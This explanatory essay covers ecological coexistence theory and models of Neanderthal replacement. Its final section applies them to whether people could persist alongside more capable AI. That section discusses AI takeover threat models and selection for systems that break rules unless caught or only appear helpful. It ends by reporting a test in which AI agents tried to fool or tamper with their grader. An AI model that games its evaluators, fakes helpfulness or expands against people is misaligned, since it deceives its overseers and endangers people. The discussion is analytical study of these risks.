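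"Fitness" has several meanings too. Cui and colleagues use the species' growth rates in an empty habitat and state the condition for coexistence as

α12/α22 < r1/r2 < α11/α21

where each α is now the absolute amount of growth lost per competitor. In the opening example, r1/r2 is 1, so the species are equally fit by this definition, while Chesson's formula gives species 1 a 1.5-fold disadvantage. Both definitions predict coexistence. The range that permits it runs from 0.9 to 2.5, with a geometric midpoint of 1.5, and Chesson's ratio measures how far the pair lies from that midpoint. Barabás and colleagues prefer the term "competitive advantage" for what Chesson calls fitness.

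Jürg Spaak and Frederik De Laender compared earlier definitions in 2020 and proposed one that applies to many more models. Their definition uses each species' growth rate in an empty habitat, when rare among its competitors, and among an equivalent number of its own kind. For species 1 in the opening example, these rates are 1, 0.1 and −0.5. The niche difference is the gap between the second and third rates divided by the gap between the first and third, or 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. This equals 1 − ρ, as it should in the Lotka–Volterra model.

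Outside that model, the definitions can diverge. *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* (2023) sorted the available methods into three groups and applied four of them to the same simulated and experimental data. The methods gave different results for how resource supply affected niche and fitness differences in the simulation, and for how plant traits affected them in the experiment. Findings that link traits to niche differences may therefore depend partly on the definition chosen.

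### Numbers without biological causes

In books published in 2022, Peter Abrams and Mark McPeek argue that ecologists must explain coexistence through the underlying biological processes and traits, which niche and fitness differences cannot identify. Two bird species that eat different seeds and two tree species that suffer from different soil fungi could have the same niche overlap of 0.6 and the same 1.5-fold fitness difference. Killing the fungi might eliminate the weaker tree species but would not affect the birds.

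Adler and colleagues concede that estimates of niche and fitness differences cannot explain biologically why species coexist, but they argue that the estimates let ecologists compare communities whose biology is completely different. They suggest measuring the strength of stabilization first and then looking for the processes that cause it, though they give an example from their own work where this approach would have failed. Several of them had proposed that plants competing for water coexist through a trade-off between fast growth and tolerance of dry soil. Measuring niche and fitness differences in the field would have revealed nothing about this trade-off, so testing the idea required a model that included the plants' physiology.

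### The range of growth rates that permits coexistence

Several alternatives avoid the split, but *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes the field as "largely fractured", with few attempts to reconcile its schools of thought.

In 2017, Serguei Saavedra and colleagues proposed a structural approach that measures how wide a range of growth rates allows every species to have a positive abundance at equilibrium. On a diagram with the two growth rates as axes, the range in the opening example, from 0.9 to 2.5, forms a cone that covers 26 of the 90 degrees, or 29%. The cone's width reflects the niche overlap, since 2.5/0.9 is 1/ρ². The example pair, with equal growth rates, lies only 3 degrees from the edge, and species 1 would disappear if its growth rate fell by more than 10%.

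Unlike ρ, this measure extends naturally to larger communities. In the earlier example, where species 3 rescued species 1 by holding back species 2, all three species persist under about 9% of the possible combinations of growth rates, measured by angle. These combinations include equal growth rates, at which species 1 and 2 could not coexist as a pair.

*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* points out that the equilibrium this approach finds may be unstable. For example, when α12 = 1.1 and α21 = 1.2, the species have an equilibrium at abundances of 0.31 and 0.63, but any small disturbance leads one of them to exclude the other. Ecologists must therefore test stability separately.

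### Requirements and impacts

Resource-based niche theory, which David Tilman developed around 1980, describes each species by its requirement niche, the resource levels at which its population neither grows nor shrinks, and its impact niche, the way it depletes each resource. The outcome of competition also depends on the ratio in which the environment supplies the resources.

Letten, Ke and Fukami translated between the two theories in *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* (2017). In their model, the supply ratio affects the fitness ratio, the overlap between the species' impacts affects the niche difference, and the species' requirements can affect both. When resources regrow, as the birds' seeds do, supply can also change the overlap slightly.

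The birds show that predicting coexistence can require knowing species' impacts on their food as well as what they eat. Suppose that each bird eats as before but also spoils enough of its rival's favourite seeds to deplete both kinds equally fast. Their niche overlap rises from 0.6 to 1. Species 2 now leaves only 25% of each kind of seed, so a rare bird of species 1 gets 1 unit of food instead of 2.2. It needs 2, so species 1 dies out.

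### Removing mechanisms in a simulation

Chesson's division of the invasion growth rate into the storage effect and other mechanisms has also had critics, and a newer method replaces its approximations. In *Expanded modern coexistence theory for empirical applications* (2019), Stephen Ellner and colleagues calculate a species' growth when rare with some mechanisms removed and others retained. Suppose that separate enemies and a variable climate both help a rare species:

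| Mechanisms in the simulation | Growth rate when rare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.10 |
| Variable climate only | −0.04 |
| Separate enemies only | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.09 |

The climate contributes 0.06 and the enemies 0.08. Neither alone would make the species' growth rate positive, but together they would raise it from −0.10 to 0.04. Their interaction adds another 0.05, bringing it to 0.09. The method does not require small fluctuations. Ellner and colleagues also applied it to plant–soil feedbacks and to beach grasses that help each other.

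*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* rejects the idea that a mechanism matters only if the species would decline without it. Suppose that relative nonlinearity adds 0.1 to a species' growth rate, the storage effect adds 0.2, and everything else contributes −0.15, so the species grows at 0.15. It would decline without the storage effect but still increase without relative nonlinearity. Both mechanisms nevertheless help to make the growth rate positive, and the storage effect contributes twice as much.

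Johnson and Hastings also questioned how ecologists compare an invader with residents. Chesson multiplied the residents' growth rates by scaling factors chosen to cancel the shared effects of competition. With several residents, small measurement errors can change these factors greatly. Suppose two residents and an invader all respond equally to food, but respond to enemies with strengths of 1 and 1.1 for the residents and 1.05 for the invader. Both factors are then 0.5. If a researcher measures 1.1 as 1.02, an error of 7%, the factors become −1.5 and 2.5. The calculation then adds the first resident's growth when it should subtract it.

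Cancelling the effects of competition also hides how much ordinary differences in food or enemies contribute, which field ecologists usually want to measure. For real communities, Johnson and Hastings recommend giving every resident equal weight, or adjusting for generation time if some species have much shorter generations than others. They also describe a method that compares a species when rare with the same species when common. All these methods give the same invasion growth rate but attribute different amounts of it to each mechanism.

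### What to compare a community with

Adler and colleagues accept that such choices are partly arbitrary, but argue that ecologists cannot avoid them. To measure what a process contributes, ecologists must compare the real community with a counterfactual one that lacks that process. Even the competitive exclusion principle describes an imagined world in which species have no niche differences.

One dispute is over how to measure the benefit of using different resources. The actual community could be compared with one where all species respond identically to every resource, or with one where only one resource is limiting. For the two birds, these choices give opposite answers. A rare bird of species 1 gets 0.2 units more food than it needs. If both species ate both kinds of seed at a rate of 2, it would fall 1 unit short, so having different diets benefits it by 1.2 units. If only small seeds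 existed, species 2 could barely feed itself and a rare bird of species 1 would have a surplus of 1 unit, so by that comparison the second food reduces species 1's surplus by 0.8 units.

Both answers are valid. The first comparison tests whether distinct diets protect species 1, while a decision about planting more large-seeded shrubs needs one closer to the second. Adler and colleagues conclude that the choice of comparison should fit the question, which is a reasonable defence if researchers state which one they made.

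The split is most useful for comparing many pairs of species or several experimental treatments, all measured the same way, as in the studies of evolutionary relatedness and soil microbes. It is much less informative for a single pair measured under one set of conditions. To find out whether a warmer climate threatens coexistence, Adler and colleagues would skip the split and calculate whether each species still increases when rare.

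The limit 1/ρ also remains valid for a pair that follows the Lotka–Volterra model or a close relative of it, because it exactly restates the conditions for mutual invasibility. If the competition coefficients change, the weaker species' disadvantage may change along with the limit, so an ecologist has to recalculate that species' growth when rare. No such simple limit exists for communities of three or more species.

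## Two human populations of unequal ability: models of Neanderthals and modern humans

Researchers have used two-species models to study how modern humans replaced Neanderthals, who may have been less well equipped. According to *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018), Neanderthals were the only humans in Europe for some 350,000 years. Modern humans from Africa reached the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, at least 120,000 years ago but spread through Europe only from about 45,000 years ago. Within about 6,000 years of that, Neanderthals disappeared from nearly all of the continent. The two populations interbred, and 1 to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals.

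Some Neanderthals may have lasted longer. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* describes a population in southern Iberia that survived until perhaps 36,000 years ago, in a semi-desert region that was a refuge until modern humans arrived. Dates this late are disputed, because contamination with modern carbon makes old remains look younger than they are.

Niche differences probably gave Neanderthals and modern humans little protection from competitive exclusion. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two populations exploited similar niches. An early model by Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, assumed that they shared a niche, which made Neanderthal extinction seem unavoidable. Researchers have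 since used models to examine how a competitive difference could have arisen and whether extinction required one.

### Culture and population size

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka–Volterra model. Larger populations produce more innovations, which raise their "culture level", and a higher culture level lets a region support more people. The three researchers and two others later published a version that counts skilled people instead (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*). If the two populations have identical abilities, its equations are

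dN1/dt = r N1 (1 − (N1 + b N2)/M1)

dN2/dt = r N2 (1 − (N2 + b N1)/M2)

N1 and N2 are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans, and M1 and M2 are the numbers of each that the region could support. The strength of competition between the populations relative to competition within them is b. Each population's M has a low value, ML, until its number of skilled people reaches a threshold, and then jumps to a high value, MH. Children learn from a random member of their own population. Some people later lose the skill and others discover it, so the skilled share of a population settles at a fixed level.

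Suppose that ML is 400, MH is 1,000, the threshold is 250 skilled people, and half of any population is skilled in the long run. A population living alone can then remain at either size, because a population of 400 has only 200 skilled members, which is below the threshold, while a population of 1,000 has 500.

If modern humans are established at the high level, a rare Neanderthal population at the low level grows at the rate r (1 − b MH/ML), so it dies out if b is above ML/MH, which is 0.4 in this example. In Chesson's terms, b is the niche overlap and MH/ML is the fitness ratio. The Neanderthals have a 2.5-fold disadvantage even though they learn just as well as modern humans. If they had reached the high level first, they would have had the advantage.

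A small group can also displace a larger one. Suppose 300 modern humans, all skilled, enter a region with 400 Neanderthals, and b is 0.8. If skills change at a tenth of the rate r, the newcomers multiply before many of them lose the skill. They approach 1,000, and the Neanderthals die out. If skills change ten times as fast as r, the number of skilled newcomers falls below 250 almost immediately, and the two populations settle at about 220 each. Gilpin and colleagues likewise found that exclusion is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes.

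A modest difference in learning ability would have a similar effect. If 70% of modern humans were skilled in the long run, a population of 400 would have 280 skilled members and would always rise to the high level.

Researchers disagree about whether modern humans had a higher culture level. Wakano and colleagues cite archaeologists who see no substantial cognitive or technological differences between the two populations in the archaeological record. Modern humans seem to have been more numerous, and Paul Mellars and Jennifer French reported in 2011 that the population of western Europe increased tenfold around the time of the replacement. If that increase reflected a tenfold difference in how many of each population the land could support, Neanderthals could have persisted only with a niche overlap below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with similar niches.

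When Wakano and colleagues modelled the populations spreading across a landscape, modern humans often advanced in two waves. The first was sparse and had few skilled people, and the two populations could live in the same regions for a long time unless their niches overlapped almost completely. The second wave, driven by the difference in culture, could then eliminate the Neanderthals. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* notes that this matches the archaeological record, in which Neanderthals coexisted with earlier modern humans and their extinction coincided with the spread of new stone tools.

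An advancing population's minimum speed in this model is 2√(D × its invasion growth rate), where D measures how far people move. With b at 0.8 and both populations at the low level, modern humans would advance through Neanderthal territory at less than half their speed through empty land. They are estimated to have spread into Europe at 0.4 to 0.5 km a year, and to have later resettled land emptied by the ice age at 0.4 to 1.1 km a year. These ranges overlap, so they only weakly support the predicted slowdown.

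### A border held by disease

None of this explains why modern humans stayed in the Levant for tens of thousands of years before they expanded. In *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone*, Greenbaum, Getz and colleagues (2019) propose that infectious disease kept both populations from expanding. The two populations had lived apart for several hundred thousand years, so each probably tolerated its own diseases but not the other's. A band that moved into the other population's territory would have met many new diseases at once.

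In the main model, the burden on each population is the number of new diseases it is vulnerable to, multiplied by the average share of people that one epidemic infects. A heavier burden makes the population reduce its contact with others. The remaining contact includes some interbreeding, which brings in genes for resistance and so reduces the number of dangerous diseases. Contact drops sharply at first, stays low for a long period while resistance slowly accumulates, and then recovers.

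The two populations need not recover at the same rate. In one simulation, population 1 was vulnerable to 60 new diseases and population 2 to 100. Population 1 suffered less, so it kept up more contact and acquired resistance genes faster. By the time it was resistant to all 60, population 2 was still vulnerable to about 75. Greenbaum and colleagues suggest that modern humans, who came from the tropics, were in the position of population 1, because the tropics have more human diseases than temperate regions.

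In a second model, disease causes deaths instead of changes in behaviour. Each population starts at a density of 2, and if those densities lasted, resistance would remove all extra deaths within 50 units of time. But disease thins out both populations, so they meet and interbreed less, and the extra deaths take longer to disappear. Adding competition for resources lengthens the stable period further.

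Disease at the border could have offset a large competitive disadvantage for Neanderthals. In the earlier example with b = 0.8, skilled modern humans entering Neanderthal territory increase at 68% of their maximum rate. If that maximum is 2% a year, diseases that kill an extra 1.4% of them a year would stop the advance. An extra 2% would stop it even without competition.

Disease in this model keeps a stronger competitor from taking over, as specialist enemies do among trees. But a tree's enemies do most harm where their host is common, which helps rare species. The diseases in this model do most harm to whichever population is locally rare, because its members are surrounded by carriers. Neither population can invade the other's territory, as in the "first arrival wins" outcome of the Lotka–Volterra model. Disease could therefore keep the two apart, but it would not have protected a few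 Neanderthals living among modern humans.

The protection was also temporary because it depended on modern humans' vulnerability to disease, which interbreeding at the border gradually removed. Modern humans then carried diseases into regions where Neanderthals had never been exposed to them and had no acquired resistance. Greenbaum and colleagues compare this with the European colonization of the Americas and with the grey squirrels that brought squirrelpox to Britain. Grey squirrels tolerate the virus, but it kills almost every red squirrel that catches it.

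The evidence for this account is indirect. Neanderthal genes in living people are unusually common in regions of the genome related to immunity, as expected if disease resistance had mattered. But Greenbaum and colleagues had no ancient disease samples to test, and their equations contain no geography, so they interpret low contact as a stationary border. Different climate adaptations could also have kept the populations apart, although the researchers argue that these would not explain why the border collapsed so quickly.

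### Whether chance was enough

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, tested whether drift could explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals. In their model, each vacated territory in Europe goes to a copy of a randomly chosen band, whichever population it belongs to. Bands of modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa, and none go the other way. Modern humans can therefore return to Europe after dying out there, but Neanderthals cannot, so modern humans always take over eventually.

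In a Europe of 100 bands, the descendants of a new band have only about a 1% chance of taking over. But if 300 such bands arrive at widely spaced times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Assuming 12,000 years of coexistence and 5,000 people in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman would reject their neutral model only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. This test is lenient, because the model fails only if the replacement would be among its fastest 5%. If coexistence lasted 5,000 years, territories would have to change hands about every 200 years for the model to pass.

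Shultz and colleagues compared drift with a competitive advantage. They placed 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands in a line, so the two populations competed for territory only where they met. The table gives their model's results if a band lasts 20 years on average.

| Chance that modern humans win a contested territory | Their advantage | Chance that they take over | Average time until one population takes over |
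|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% | 50,000 years |
| 51% | 4% | 88% | 38,000 years |
| 52% | 8% | 98% | 24,000 years |
| 55% | 22% | almost 100% | 10,000 years |
| 61% | 56% | almost 100% | 4,500 years |

An advantage of 8% makes the outcome nearly certain, but only a larger one matches the speed seen in the archaeological record. The last row corresponds to a genetic simulation by Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen, who estimated that harmful mutations made Neanderthals 63% as fit as modern humans.

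Drift also predicts that the border would have moved back and forth, bringing Neanderthals deep into Africa, where nobody has found their fossils or tools. Modern humans also replaced at least two other archaic populations, in Africa and Asia. If either side had been equally likely to replace the other each time, the chance of modern humans prevailing in all three cases would be one in eight.

Shultz and colleagues argue that one-way migration is a hidden advantage, since something must explain why only one population could spread. This objection is weaker against Kolodny and Feldman's other simulations, in which bands moved both ways and the larger African population still usually won. A large continent can support more bands whatever their abilities. The evidence favours some advantage for modern humans, though not necessarily greater intelligence, because fitness in these models means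 only success in replacing other bands.

### Small populations and climate

Neanderthals might also have died out without any competitor. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates at low numbers, and random variation in births and deaths. They concluded that these might have been enough to cause extinction, even if Neanderthals had the same cognitive, social and cultural traits as modern humans.

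The genetic evidence for this is mixed. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* confirms that Neanderthals had a much smaller effective population size, which determines how fast genetic variety is lost, than modern humans. But it found no significant increase in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals, so the last ones do not appear to have been in genetic decline, though Neanderthals could have been vulnerable throughout their history.

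Climate by itself is a weaker explanation. Wakano and colleagues note that Neanderthals had repeatedly recovered when conditions improved, and that in Germany they may have been most numerous just before modern humans arrived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the area suitable for Neanderthals was stable or growing while their population shrank. It suggests this happened because the population had fragmented, so groups could no longer reach better land or exchange members.

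In a simulation described in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, which comes from the research institute's own press release, only competition reproduced the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance. Abrupt climate change and interbreeding did not. Competition had this effect only when modern humans were markedly better at using food resources. An explanation based on a small Neanderthal population is compatible with one based on a stronger competitor, because a small population is less able to withstand any additional loss.

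### Absorption and the meaning of exclusion

Hardin stated the competitive exclusion principle for populations that do not interbreed, so it does not strictly apply to Neanderthals and modern humans, who did. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows how interbreeding could have made the Neanderthals disappear without competition. In the model, small numbers of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal groups, and neither population has an advantage. Almost all the Neanderthal genes disappear within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

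This process gradually dilutes Neanderthal ancestry. If newcomers make up 1% of the parents in each generation, that ancestry falls to 2% after about 390 generations, or nearly 10,000 years. No group has to starve or lose its territory, and most Neanderthals could have living descendants. Yet no Neanderthal population remains, so an archaeologist would see the same disappearance that exclusion produces.

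Genomes can help distinguish absorption from exclusion, because the last members of an absorbed population should carry a large share of the other population's DNA. *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans* (2011) proposed this test for late Neanderthals in the Middle East. In its model, exchanging one pair of individuals about every 77 generations is enough to explain the Neanderthal DNA in people today. Greenbaum and colleagues cite genomes of late European Neanderthals that suggest more genes passed from Neanderthals into modern humans than the other way. This counts against absorption as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance in Europe, although none of those Neanderthals came from the Levant, where contact lasted longest.

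Whether Neanderthals survived depends partly on what counts as survival. Several billion people get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, which adds up to far more Neanderthal DNA than the Neanderthals carried at any one time. But it survives as scattered fragments, and no group lives as Neanderthals did.

An earlier mixture may have had an equally ambiguous result. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* suggests that Neanderthals descended partly from early modern humans who spread into Europe and interbred with the people already there. On this hypothesis, the newcomers' Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA, which trace male and female descent, completely replaced the local ones, but only about 5% of the rest of the newcomers' genome survived.

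## Could any of these mechanisms protect people from more capable AI?

Some writers expect the gap between people and future AI systems to be much larger than the one between modern humans and Neanderthals, and they draw on the same ecological ideas. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that species rarely survive superior competitors, a claim the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted in 2000. Competition experiments give it some support, because few pairs of the Californian annual plants had a large enough niche difference to coexist. But whenever two unequal species coexist, the weaker one survives a superior competitor, so the claim is reliable only if "superior" means better at using the same resources.

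Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies and armies compete, so they will tend to adopt whichever systems work best, including ones with looser constraints. For example, a system whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. Over many generations, selection would favor systems that promote their own spread, whatever their makers intended.

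Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will be both more capable and fitter than people, often vastly so. He notes that computer chips run at least a million times as fast as neurons, so a machine could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. Software can also copy itself exactly, while people need nine months and then about 20 years to produce an adult.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction seldom depends on which species is more intelligent. Their main example is the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants probably changed the atmosphere and helped to eliminate about three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They say that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI does none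 of these by itself. They add that a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive because they supply its energy, chips and raw materials.

The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but it doesn't show that a large advantage in intelligence is harmless. Richards and colleagues accept that people have exterminated less intelligent species. They also concede that AI might no longer need people if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, though they think this is a distant prospect and that people could intervene at many points along the way. Their strongest argument is therefore that AI currently depends on people, and it weakens as more of this work is automated.

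### Capability and competitive fitness

Hendrycks moves quickly from capability to fitness, by which he means how far and how fast a system spreads. That is closer to the growth rate r in the Lotka–Volterra model than to Chesson's κ. In that model, faster copying brings the outcome sooner but doesn't change who can invade whom. Copying speed matters more where competitors race for newly opened ground, because a weaker competitor without a refuge must then colonize faster than the stronger one to survive, and people would be both weaker and slower. Faster thinking raises κ only if it helps AI harvest more of what limits both populations, or manage on less of it.

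Suppose AI is F times as fit as people and their niche overlap is ρ. A rare human population would grow at 1 − ρF times the rate it would reach without a competitor. With F = 50 and an overlap of 0.01, competition halves that growth, but the population still increases. With an overlap of 0.03, it dies out. The effect of a large gap in capability is therefore proportional to how much the two populations limit each other. If the fitness difference were a millionfold, people could persist only with an overlap below one millionth.

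Neither Hendrycks nor Richards and colleagues estimate the niche overlap or the fitness ratio between people and AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) and *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) model the two populations directly, but they don't give values for the overlap or the ratio.

Whether people would keep enough land depends largely on what would stop AI from expanding. Suppose people need a fifth of the world's usable land. If a shortage of some metal used in chips stops AI growth when data centres and power plants cover 30% of the land, people have plenty left. If only a shortage of land stops it, and AI can keep expanding until 5% remains free, people have too little. The systems could be equally capable in the two cases. But a more capable system might find a substitute for the metal, and land would then become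 the limit.

Niche overlap between people and AI could be high even though AI systems don't eat. In the earlier bird example, species 1 died out when its rival began to spoil seeds that the rival didn't eat. Low overlap wouldn't be enough to protect people either. If people had almost no effect on AI, ρ would be tiny, but AI could still take more than people could spare. It would be safer to estimate the total harm that an AI population would do to human growth once that population had reached its own limits.

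The invasion test also assumes a rare human population, and people may do badly when rare for reasons unrelated to AI. A few thousand survivors could not run fertilizer plants or hospitals. People might therefore fail the test and still persist indefinitely, as long as their numbers stayed high enough for their institutions to work.

### What each mechanism would need

The limits in the third column below come from the ecological models described earlier and hold only under those models' assumptions. The second and fourth columns are untested inferences by analogy, except in the last row, where Lo and Zhao modelled people and AI directly.

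| Mechanism | What it would need | Largest disadvantage it can offset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist enemies or shared failures | Losses that grow as one AI system becomes common and that spare people | Tenfold, if the common competitor loses 90% of its offspring everywhere and the rare one loses none | Another AI system may fill the gap, and people who rely on AI suffer too |
| Faster spread | People who reach new places well before AI | Any, if the weaker competitor spreads fast enough | Software copies spread faster than people |
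| Permanent refuge | Places or activities in which AI would decline | Any, for as many people as the refuge supports | AI may only be late in arriving |
| Storage effect | Periods that favour people, and reserves for the rest | About twofold, with fourfold swings and a fifth of adults dying each year | AI can keep reserves too |
| Relative nonlinearity | AI growth that levels off when resources are plentiful, and swings that grow when AI is common | 5.6-fold in one extreme model | The limit shrinks quickly if human growth levels off too |
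| Equalizing measures | Taxes or limits on AI, or better tools for people | None without a niche difference | They only buy time |
| Rapid niche change | AI that moves away from what people need | Depends on the new overlap | AI can also move towards it |
| Dependence on people | AI that cannot recover from failures without human help | Not expressed as a fitness ratio | It fades as AI becomes self-sufficient |

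To protect people, failures of AI systems would have to be frequent as well as severe. An AI population that loses 90% of its copies once every ten generations can make up the loss by growing about 29% in each of the other nine. When a failure removes a dominant system, another AI system may take its place before people can, just as a sapling of any other species may replace a dead tree. Hendrycks expects AI populations to be varied for this reason, and compares them to a field sown with several kinds of seed so that a single disease cannot destroy the whole crop.

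An AI failure that also harms people resembles a generalist enemy. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that keeping the ability to manage without AI slows people's growth in normal times, and that only those who have kept it reproduce during a failure. Selection then favours a share of such people equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the proportional reduction in their growth. If each AI generation has a 0.2% chance of failure, 50 of them pass in a human generation and keeping the ability reduces growth by 30%, that share is 32%. More reliable AI reduces the share, so fewer people would be prepared for a failure when failures are rarer.

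Permanent refuges are hard to identify. People need water, warmth and fertile land, whereas machines with a power supply can work in deserts and at sea. Some jobs may be safer refuges than places, because people may always want human priests and athletes. But these jobs sustain people only if they pay enough for food and housing. The physical work that Richards and colleagues list, such as mining and laying cables, protects people only until someone automates it, much as an island protects a weaker species only until a competitor reaches it.

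For fluctuations to protect people, some periods would have to be bad for AI and good for people. A long power shortage might be one, at least for people who can farm without electricity. But an operator can store a model for years at little cost and run it again when power returns, which protects AI much as dormant seeds protect a desert plant. Lo and Zhao also estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. During a good period too short for people to raise many children, developers could have dozens of chances to fix the weakness in AI that made it possible.

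This difference in pace also affects how long equalizing measures can delay exclusion. A species with a 10% disadvantage and no niche difference falls from half of the community to 1% in 48 generations. That would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but 12 to 48 years if the advantage compounds with each AI generation of three months to a year.

Rapid change in AI could widen or narrow the niche difference between AI and people. Systems that moved into deserts or space would leave people more of what they need. But selection also favors variants that can use what a competitor leaves untouched, as it did among the seed-eating birds. Even an accurate measurement of today's niche difference would therefore be weak evidence of what it will be in a decade.

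### Shared failures and targeted human help

Lo and Zhao's model includes both shared failures and dependence on people. It treats a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, as an individual. Individuals with the same inherited behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of AI models. Each individual either puts all its resources into making more copies or spends a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned. They don't assume that AI systems care about people or plan to cooperate with them.

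In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that strikes every member of a lineage, such as a flaw in the software they share. Afterwards each member leaves hA copies by its own means and another hH if people restore it. People restore a member that has helped them with probability s and one that has not with probability 1 − s. If people give no other rewards, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose members help with frequency

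f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula requires s to be above one half. If people restore all AI systems alike, selection never favours helping them, because the helpers pay the cost while every lineage shares the benefits of a thriving human population.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance. Suppose that failures strike in 5% of generations, helping costs 10% of resources, people identify helpers perfectly and AI cannot recover alone. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. If all its members help, it survives failures intact but leaves 10% fewer copies in normal generations. Averaged over all generations, its logarithmic growth rate falls by 0.100 if all members help, 0.083 if half do and 0.125 if a tenth do. The best share is half, as the formula predicts.

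The second term is the help people mistakenly give to systems that did nothing for them, and the third is the AI's own ability to recover. Both reduce the value of the insurance.

Whether people survive is a separate question. In the model, human growth rises with aligned AI activity and falls with self-directed activity, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive only if the aligned share of its activity exceeds a threshold. When AI's influence can become very large, that threshold is close to h/(h + b), where h is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity and b is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity. If h is half of b, the threshold is about a third. The table uses a threshold of a third and the same p and c as before, and assumes that AI can outgrow people without their help wherever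 it has some ability to recover.

| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | AI's own recovery, relative to human help (hA/hH) | Aligned share that selection favours | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% | They increase |
| 95% | 5% | 39% | They increase |
| 95% | 20% | 24% | They die out |
| 95% | 45% | 0 | They die out |

In the third row, people die out even though nearly a quarter of AI activity benefits them. If self-directed activity did as much harm as aligned activity did good, the threshold would be one half, and people would die out in the second row too.

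### How the protection fades

Lo and Zhao describe several ways for AI to move down this table. Developers might make AI better at repairing itself. If a lineage recovers more by putting resources into its own repair than by putting the same amount into services to people, selection eliminates the services entirely. Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. When people can restore only a fixed amount of computing power after a failure, each member of a larger AI population receives less help and so gains less by earning it.

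People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from it, including people who don't check. In the model, careful and careless people are hereditary types, and the careful type dwindles when the benefits are fully shared. This is the least realistic part of the argument, because a government can pay inspectors out of taxes.

In Chesson's terms, dependence on people protects them when it is complete but can harm them when it is partial. If AI cannot recover from failures without human help, and that help shrinks as people become fewer, a declining human population leaves AI weaker after every failure. AI numbers then fall and people recover, so being rare helps people somewhat. If AI can recover and grow without people, their help becomes less valuable as their population declines, and selection favours even less aligned activity.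 People then do worse as they become rarer, as in the "first arrival wins" outcome of the Lotka–Volterra model.

The outcome can depend heavily on luck in the partial case, where human help grows with human numbers but AI can also recover alone. Lo and Zhao simulated this case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only when failures struck. In 52% of the runs, the aligned share passed the threshold within ten human generations, and people kept increasing after that. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while people multiplied. In one unsuccessful run, AI had a single failure and became abundant before people could make their help valuable enough.

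Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters in which AI could not recover alone. Selection favoured enough aligned activity for human survival in only 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 99.7% when they assumed frequent failures, accurate targeting, a low threshold and services that took little to provide, all together. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a probability of human survival.

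Rewards in normal times protect people better than repairs after failures. If people give helpful systems extra resources worth 20% of normal earnings, the share of successful combinations rises from 2.4% to 36%. Selection favours full alignment, however rare failures are, once the reward multiplied by 2s − 1, where s is accuracy, covers what a system loses by helping. If that loss is 10% and accuracy is 95%, a reward of about 11% is enough. But people would have to reward every helpful system, so the total reward would grow with the AI population.

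Penalties work only within limits. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people restrict the copying of systems that they judge unhelpful, and 10% of these judgements are wrong. Genuinely helpful systems spread fastest if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range, systems that ignore people do better. Above it, systems that only appear helpful do best, because honest ones are still penalised by mistake.

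Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at the AI company OpenAI as evidence that AI systems can target the evaluation itself. In the test, much of the activity of roughly 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

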